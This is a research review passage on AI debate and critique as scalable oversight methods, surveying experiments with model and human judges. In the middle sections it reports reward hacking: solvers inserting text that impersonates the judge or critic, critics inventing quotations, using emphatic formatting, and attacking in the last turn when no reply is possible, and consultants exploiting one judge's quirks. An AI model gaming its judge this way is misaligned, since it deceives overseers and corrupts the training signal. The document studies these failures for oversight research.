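An early attempt to train debaters at Anthropic, which Ansh Radhakrishnan described in 2023, used a single round of debate and did not significantly improve judge accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues had more success training Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to debate. The task was again QuALITY, with the story hidden from the judge. They fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human decisions from earlier debates and consultancies because the original version agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

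The debater first learned to imitate transcripts of earlier debates, then practised against copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches for the same answer, and the debate continued separately from each. The judge's average confidence in that answer at the end became the speech's reward, r. Training then raised the model's preference for the better speech towards a target of

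1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₀ − r₁))),

where r₀ and r₁ are the rewards of the two speeches. If the judge ends up 80% confident after one speech and 60% confident after the other, the target preference for the first is about 80%. A smaller difference in reward gives a target closer to 50%, so the model learns most from choices that made a real difference to the judge.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, even though the training never used the right answers. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, persuading the judge about half the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

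Arnesen and colleagues also tested how a second debater affects the judge's accuracy. Judges were right 68% of the time with a single consultant, and 72% when the researchers ran one consultancy for each answer and averaged the judge's verdicts. Accuracy rose to 75% in what they call double consultancy, where the judge reads both consultants' speeches together but neither consultant has seen the other's. Full debate reached 77%.

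Most of debate's nine-point advantage over ordinary consultancy therefore comes from the judge hearing a case for each answer. At most two of those points could come from the debaters' replies to each other, and even those may reflect differences in how debaters and consultants were trained. Debates with one round, which leave no room for replies, were also as accurate as debates with two. These results fit poorly with the theory that debate works through refutation. The 8-billion-parameter model may refute badly, or the judge may ignore good refutations, but the experiment can't show which.

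Training against an opponent seemed to improve what the models learned. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more of the story than at the start, while consultants quoted less and mostly repeated themselves. The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Its ranking of the debaters had a correlation of 0.98 with the trained judge's, but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned tricks that worked on that particular judge.

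### Training a model that chooses its own answer

The experiments so far assigned each debater an answer. A developer, however, wants a model that gives good answers without being assigned them, and needs debate only as a source of training rewards. The model may learn to reward hack, earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows this happening without an opposing debater. It trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, using rewards from a model judge that did not have the answers. The share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct solutions stayed at 20%.

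Wells and colleagues (2026) and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) both added an opponent. In both experiments, a model solves a mathematics problem, a copy of it criticises the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The solver gains if the judge accepts the solution, and the critic gains if the judge rejects it.

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on competition problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on the true answers. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic first agreed that a solution was right, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The accuracy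 figures come from a single run of each method. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments).

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used harder problems and a stronger model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed and voted eight times on each solution. A solver that won six votes received a reward of 0.75, and the critic received 0.25. For comparison, the team trained a solver by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the judge scores each solution without seeing a critique.

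Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with RLAIF, a modest difference of about two points. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy that RLAIF lost to the judge's errors. The results after the peak matter more, because a developer who lacks the true answers cannot tell when to stop training. Under RLAIF, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert remarks that posed as the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With debate, the solver did not learn to do this, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy held near its peak. However, debate training was slower, with a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch used for solutions, which may have delayed some of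 the hacking.

Extra rounds helped when the judge was weaker. The team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to under fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Letting the solver reply to the critique then made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate, although the reply had brought no benefit with the normal judge.

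### A critic that exploits the judge

Debate prevented the solver from hacking the judge but let the critic hack it instead. In early runs, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words. They think current models will hack the judge by default without some such restriction. Even with the limit, critics used bold type and capital letters, and against the weakened judge they invented quotations. By the end of training, a critic told to confirm correct solutions behaved just like one told to attack them.

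Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, are not very worried about a dishonest critic, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic's job is therefore to attack the solution as hard as it can, whether or not the solution is right. This defence is reasonable as long as real mistakes remain easier to attack than correct work. They admit that a word limit may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error, which could let that error through. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues still described exploitation of the judge as an open problem.

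A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues bears on the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell. They trained a critic with access to the true answers. When its reward depended on classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When its reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved slowly. The critic could evidently learn to recognise the truth but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

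It is also uncertain whether the critic needs training. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated debate training with best-of-N selection, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both solver and critic and several weaker models as judges. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but also selecting the critic's most effective attacks made almost no difference. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic does need training, because in their preliminary runs, training with a critic that did not learn alongside the solver did no better than RLAIF. Arcadia Alignment's main results cover only 28 questions in three subjects, too few to reveal a small benefit. Selection is also a limited substitute for training, because it works on one question at a time and cannot teach a solver a trick to use on every question,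 such as posing as the judge.

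## Judges who have the same information but less ability

Most of the experiments that found debate helpful hid a story from the judge. Such a judge knows less than the debaters but may be just as capable, and could answer most of the questions alone after reading the story. People who supervise a highly capable AI system may instead have every relevant document but be unable to follow a proof or find the flaw in a program.

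Debate can also succeed more easily when the text is hidden from the judge, because the debaters' quotations can raise accuracy even without their arguments, as Khan and colleagues found. Quotations help much less when the judge already has the whole text but cannot work out what follows from it.

Researchers have also tested debate across an ability gap, where the judge and debaters see the same material but differ in knowledge or reasoning. Michael and colleagues warned in 2023 that debate might work differently on questions that are harder or draw on a large body of expert knowledge. The best arguments on both sides might be too complex for the judge to follow, leaving a stalemate. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues have since studied the limits of debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

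### Comparing debate with no help at all

A judge who can see everything the debaters see can also try to answer the question alone. This baseline, called direct answering, shows whether the judge gains anything from the stronger system. A comparison with consultancy cannot show this, because a consultant may make the judge less accurate. For example, if a judge scores 70% alone, 60% after consultancy and 67% after debate, debate beats consultancy by seven points but is still three points worse than direct answering.

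In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared all three on nine tasks, with 128 questions per task. The debaters and consultants were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and another copy of Gemini Pro 1.5. In three tasks, including QuALITY, the judge could not see an article that the debaters and consultants could. In five others, the judge saw the same text as they did. These five covered school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, general exam questions and graduate-level science. The ninth task used questions with images, which the judge could also see. Every question had two possible answers, and debates lasted three rounds.

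Debate beat consultancy on every task, but its advantage over direct answering depended on the task and the judge:

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, article hidden | Debate against direct answering, same text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Even where debate helped, every judge did better when it could read the article itself. The two middle judges are the most informative on the same-text tasks, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger model to learn from. The gain for GPT-3.5 was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the questions with images, and debate made no clear difference on those.

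Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training put debate at a disadvantage. Developers train and test models mostly on direct questions, so judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for them, and some training in it might help. They also found that one round of debate worked as well as three, which is some evidence against the idea that replies expose errors. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or lowered their accuracy, perhaps because they relied on their own weaker reasoning instead of the debaters'.

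### When the stronger model picks its own answer

Assigning answers at random makes half the advice wrong, which is far more than a capable model would get wrong if it chose its own answers. In open consultancy, which Fabien Roger described in 2024, the adviser picks the answer it argues for. Kenton and colleagues added open debate, in which one debater picks an answer and the other has to oppose it. For this they reused earlier sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the right answer on 88% of questions with an article hidden from the judge, 84% of those where the judge had the same text, and 71% of those with images.

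A judge can score well with such a reliable adviser just by agreeing with it, and overall accuracy was at least as high in open consultancy as in open debate. But when the stronger model had picked the wrong answer, judges did badly in open consultancy and much better in open debate, where an opponent argued against the mistake. Judges in open debate also rejected somewhat more of the correct answers.

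A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the model's mistakes the judge accepts. This matters in training, where the model is rewarded for each accepted mistake. If a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly, a judge who always agrees is right 84 times and rewards all 16 mistakes. A second judge, who catches eight of the mistakes but wrongly rejects eight correct answers, is also right 84 times but rewards only eight mistakes. The second judge's wrong rejections also do harm, because they discourage correct answers, but they don't reinforce an error the model already makes.

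### Stronger debaters help less

Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges on QuALITY were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters by how often they won single-round debates, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the main judge. On tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, higher-rated debaters again led to more accurate verdicts. On tasks where the judge and debaters saw the same text, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness, and the choice of debater made little difference to accuracy. Best-of-four selection raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating as a debater without a significant gain in judge accuracy, which the researchers call mildly negative for debate as a training method.

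The judge's ability may matter more. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) used a similar set-up with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This is encouraging, but both debaters argued in earnest against each other, and the experiment did not test collusion between them.

### One critique instead of a debate

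In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested a more cooperative form of debate on programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether the solution is right and explains why, and the two then exchange rebuttals. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the strong model explains its solution without a critic.

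The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. It starts from two quantities. Precision is the share of approved solutions that really are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A second F1, calculated the same way, measures how well the judge rejects wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60.8% of solutions are correct and the judge approves every solution, its accuracy is 60.8% but its macro-F1 is only 0.378, because its F1 for wrong solutions is zero.

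Elasky and colleagues first tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge and later added three on mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, with the strong model named before the judge.

| Task | Models | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
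| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On code and logic, three of the five pairings did 14 to 16 points better with debate than with consultancy, and the other two did not benefit. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the Qwen gain on code to 7 points. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions that they would otherwise have approved.

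In mathematics, debate significantly outperformed consultancy for two of the three pairings, but this comparison overstates debate's benefit. Consultancy made all three judges worse than they were with the solution alone, because the long explanations persuaded them to approve wrong answers. Compared with the solution alone, debate improved the larger Qwen pairing by about 5 points and did not improve gpt-oss.

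A single critique did about as well as a full debate in every pairing that showed a gain. For checking one answer at a time, critique can therefore replace debate, and it takes less computation. This may not hold in training, where debaters could learn to use their replies better. In Google DeepMind's 2026 training experiments, a reply to the critic helped once the researchers had weakened the judge.

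Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In a sample of correct verdicts on code, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution for itself in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after debate. The conditions are plausible, but the researchers derived them from the same few pairings they use them to explain. On code and logic, the two pairings that did not benefit from debate met neither condition, so the results cannot show whether either condition is enough alone.

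The second condition is also in some doubt. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop may be because critics make mistakes on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view. Deferring to the critic works when it gives its honest opinion, but would be dangerous with a critic trained to win, like those in the 2026 experiments that learned to attack every solution.

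Julian Michael objected in the comments that a critic free to agree is closer to a grading aid than to adversarial debate. He also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because the metric rewards a judge for balancing approvals and rejections. The researchers replied that this could account for only about one point of the Qwen gain on code. Measured by plain accuracy, the five pairings that gained over consultancy improved by 2.5 to 10.9 points. Other researchers have deliberately moved away from opposed roles, including Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, who were concerned that debate rewards models for persuading the judge.

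### Human judges

Human judges might use a debate differently than a weak model would, but it is hard to create an ability gap that a dishonest debater can exploit. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt at New York University with GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of early 2024. Five people who could not program had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. Over two small pilots, they were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies. The models argued for wrong answers too poorly to fool even these judges, so the researchers dropped the project and did not count the results as evidence against debate.

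Judges may also already hold firm opinions, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates between copies of GPT-4o, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points for people with mainstream views, but for sceptics it was under 5 points and not statistically significant. The debaters could cite reference sources, so some of the benefit may again have come from evidence the judges lacked.

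Carro and colleagues ran a larger study, with 507 people across five conditions, and found that human judges improved after debate but not after consultancy. The questions covered ten topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each question offered one true and one false statement, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

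In the main debate condition, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 correct answers from 92 people), a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the judges began below chance and ended only a little above it, at a level not clearly better than guessing. The debates corrected some mistakes but left the judges far from reliable.

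Accuracy went from 51.3% before consultancy to 48.8% after it, a change well within chance. The contrast with debate is weaker than it seems because the consultancy group started ten points higher and had fewer mistakes to correct. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, too little to be conclusive with 80 to 90 people in each group.

Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But this score did not differ significantly from chance (p = 1.0). The researchers also point out that it was close to the score in the main condition, but the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 15 points lower to 13 points higher, so the true difference could be large.

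Pooling several people's verdicts looked more promising. When the researchers combined individual judgments after a debate and gave confident judges more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

Debate had mixed effects on model judges given the same questions. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models already knew many of the answers, so debate could add little. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps more when it supplies missing information than when it has to overturn an existing belief. They also see signs that it works best when the debaters are clearly stronger than the judge, but not so much stronger that the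 judge cannot evaluate their arguments. This explanation is tentative because they did not directly vary the ability gap between debaters and judge, and because people differ from models in much more than ability.
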